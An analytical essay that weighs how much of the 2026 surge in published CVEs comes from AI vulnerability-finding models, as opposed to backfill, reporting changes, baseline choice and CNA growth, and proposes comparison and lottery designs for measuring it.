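Suppose a software company published about 100 CVEs a month in 2025 and was on course to publish 110 in June 2026. It got access to a powerful AI model that April and published 220 CVEs in June. That is 110 above the trend, so AI appears to account for half of June's total.

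But the company made other changes that spring. It hired more security staff, started giving CVE numbers to minor bugs it used to fix quietly, and cleared a backlog of old reports. With perfect records, June's total might break down like this:

| Reason for the CVEs | Number |
|---|---:|
| Existing trend | 110 |
| More staff searching by hand | 30 |
| CVE numbers for minor bugs | 25 |
| Old reports cleared from the backlog | 15 |
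| Flaws that only the model would have found | 40 |
| **Total** | **220** |

The model added 40 CVEs, so the excess overstates its contribution by a factor of almost three.

The excess can also be lower than the number of flaws the model found. The model may have found 20 of the 110 flaws in the trend, because engineers let it do checks they used to do by hand. It would then have found 60 flaws, but the excess would be only 40. If the company had also put 50 of the model's flaws under one CVE number, the total would omit another 49.

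### The trend is a guess too

Even without these other changes, inferring AI's share of the rise requires estimating how many CVEs there would have been without AI. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes a yearly forecast of CVE numbers. Its February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

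In May, Jerry Gamblin, who works on the forecast, wrote that publications from January to April were 46% above it. He raised his forecast for the year to 65,632, the source of the widely quoted figure of 66,000. But he gave the February forecast as 43,757, much lower than the published median, and his new total was only 10% above that median.

The number of CVEs passed 66,000 in September. Epoch AI's dataset has 106,057 for January to November, and at November's pace the year will end above even the top of FIRST's interval. The excess depends heavily on which baseline is subtracted:

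| Baseline for January to November 2026 | Expected | Excess | Share of actual total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February forecast, as Gamblin gives it | 39,881 | 66,176 | 62% |
| Same months of 2025 | 42,369 | 63,688 | 60% |
| Gamblin's forecast from May | 59,490 | 46,567 | 44% |

The last baseline is probably too high for this purpose. Gamblin fitted it to data that included early 2026, when AI was already finding flaws, so the trend includes some of AI's contribution. Epoch AI has a similar problem with March, because Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos Preview before the April announcement.

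Growth rates also differ between databases. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, slightly more than twice as many. In Epoch AI's dataset, August's total is almost three times January's. Part of the difference may come from which date each count uses. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026) points out that neither MITRE nor the NVD tracks when a flaw was disclosed, so their data can't show how fast disclosures are growing.

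Writers explain FIRST's figure of 66,000 CVEs differently. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the increase mostly to AI tools. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) calls AI "only part of the story" and also mentions backlogs and open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. In his May analysis, Gamblin attributed the overshoot "almost entirely" to GitHub and VulnCheck, which had expanded their work as CNAs.

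### Backfill or new reports at GitHub?

GitHub published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, and VulnCheck published 837, up from 26. Their combined increase of about 4,300 almost equals the catalogue's net growth over the same period. But the total exceeded Gamblin's version of the forecast by 6,420 CVEs, and the combined increase is only about two-thirds of that, so "almost entirely" describes the growth since 2025 better than the overshoot.

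Gamblin attributes GitHub's increase to a bigger team and a campaign to give CVE numbers to old advisories that had only a GHSA ID. If he is right, much of the early growth did not come from new discoveries, by AI or anyone else.

According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests for CVE numbers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. Numbering old advisories wouldn't produce thousands of new private reports. This backfill could still explain much of the growth in CVE numbers up to April, with new reports contributing more afterwards.

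The new requests were mostly sound. GitHub assigned a CVE number to between 91% and 94% of them throughout the surge. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said in August that the first four months of the year were full of "AI slop", according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), but much of it would never have reached GitHub's CVE team, because a maintainer usually reads a report before requesting a number.

Ficorilli also said that no reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%, figures that Garrity quotes. Ficorilli concluded that the surge wasn't the work of "one person or one tool". The figures make it unlikely that one company's bug-hunting programme was responsible, at least if it reported under one name. But they don't rule out a single tool, because thousands of people could be using the same model from separate accounts.

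### Other things that changed

The number of CNAs has grown too slowly to explain much of the rise in CVEs. There were 350 in early 2024 and 450 in April 2025, according to *How the CNA thing is working out* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a post by curl's lead developer. By August 2026 there were more than 530, an increase of less than a fifth in 16 months, while the monthly number of CVEs tripled. New CNAs also take over work that others used to do. Gamblin found that MITRE's output had fallen by 29% as more vendors assigned CVE numbers to flaws in their own products.

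Easier reporting is a stronger candidate explanation. More than 1.7 million GitHub repositories now accept private reports of flaws through the site, which makes people who notice a flaw more likely to report it. GitHub doesn't say how many repositories accepted them in January, so outsiders can't tell whether each project was getting more reports or more projects were accepting them. But the number of projects would have had to grow more than fivefold in four months to explain the whole increase in reports.

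Search effort is the hardest factor to separate from AI's contribution. Epoch AI warns that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. If news about Mythos Preview persuades a company to hire ten auditors who read code by hand, AI caused their discoveries in a sense but didn't make them. If the model makes searching so cheap that the company checks ten times as much code, the extra effort is a large part of what AI contributes, so it would be wrong to subtract it.

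A change in the rules for assigning CVEs can alone raise the count. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. The monthly total for the whole catalogue was 80% higher in May 2024 than in February, probably in part for this reason. Microsoft doesn't seem to have made a similar change this year. It wrote in May that it had not changed its "bug bar", the criteria it uses to decide whether a flaw needs a fix.

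The timing of large batches also affects monthly counts. On 25 March 2026, the catalogue gained 619 records, including 248 from the WordPress security company Patchstack, 116 from the kernel project and 87 from Apple. Oracle, one of Epoch's 21 organisations, has traditionally released its fixes once a quarter, with one release in July, which could explain some of July's increase over June. But large batches can't explain a rise that has continued for seven months.

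### Gamblin and Edwards at the forum

In "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", a talk at the CVE Program's forum, Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system, so a bigger catalogue doesn't mean the situation is out of control. It can also mean more organisations are documenting flaws that used to go unrecorded. He wanted people to judge security by exploitation and fixes instead of the total number of CVEs.

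That is good advice for defenders, but it doesn't show how many of the new flaws AI found. In May, Gamblin put AI's share of all CVEs at under 1%. He seems to have based this estimate on public credits, since he mentions it alongside VulnCheck's count of 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers. Most of the growth he was explaining came from GitHub, which leaves credits out of its CVE records, so AI could have found a large share of those flaws without affecting his estimate.

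He also described most of the new volume from GitHub and VulnCheck as low-severity advisories. During the later growth, however, the share of all CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 56% in July 2026 and 58% in August. Some of this increase may be exaggerated. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when a model produces the score directly instead of working through the criteria.

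Ben Edwards, Gamblin's colleague at Empirical Security, tested the AI explanation more directly. In *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, he examined each of the 100 CNAs that publish the most CVEs. Only 24 had sped up measurably in the last 18 months. Others were steady or declining, and some, such as VulnCheck, had been accelerating since they started.

Edwards objects to analysts who pick a set of CNAs, add up their CVEs and claim an AI-driven spike. He doesn't name Epoch AI, but the description fits its method. A total for 21 organisations can rise sharply because of just three of them, which looking at each CNA separately would reveal. But a count of CNAs gives one that publishes 20 flaws a month the same weight as one that publishes 400. The 24 CNAs that sped up could easily account for most new CVEs.

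He also found that growth in the whole catalogue had already sped up in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so growth can speed up without AI. But the total took about a year and a half to double after that. In 2026, it more than doubled between June and October, mostly after Edwards gave his talk. Nobody has suggested a cause from 2022 that would suddenly have become so much stronger.

His most important point is that people decide what becomes a CVE. Even if a model finds a thousand flaws overnight, somebody has to check them, fix them and write the records. A CNA already working at full capacity would therefore publish at a steady rate even if it received many more AI reports. This weakens his own test, because the 76 CNAs without a measurable acceleration may include some with rapidly growing backlogs. GitHub, for example, has missed its internal targets for publishing advisories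 since mid-April. Some of the autumn's CVEs could be for flaws found in spring, so it is also risky to link a rise in one month to a model released the month before.

### Comparing projects at the same date

A better test would compare organisations that had access to a model with similar ones that didn't, over the same months. Suppose the invented company with 220 CVEs in June has a rival without the model that also published 100 a month in 2025 and made the same changes to its staff, rules and backlog. If the rival publishes 180 CVEs in June, its rise of 80 is an estimate of how much the first company's count would have risen without the model. The remaining 40 of the first company's rise of 120 is the model's contribution.

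Mosk's study uses Chinese and Russian firms as a comparison group. The comparison is imperfect, but the rise in disclosures the study found is stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after figures.

Epoch AI's data would allow a similar test, because at least ten of its 21 organisations took part in Glasswing, including Apple, Cisco and Mozilla. If the participants' CVE totals rose much faster than those of the others, such as SAP and Samsung, general causes like better reporting would be a less convincing explanation for the rise. However, some of the others may have had access without announcing it, and most could have used a different strong model. The comparison would therefore measure the advantage of Mythos Preview over the models the others had, which is smaller than AI's total contribution.

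A lottery would allow a fairer comparison. When more open-source projects want free access to a model than its maker can support, the maker could choose at random which projects get access first, and after three months compare them with those still waiting. The projects would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw, and report the bugs they fixed as well as their CVE numbers.
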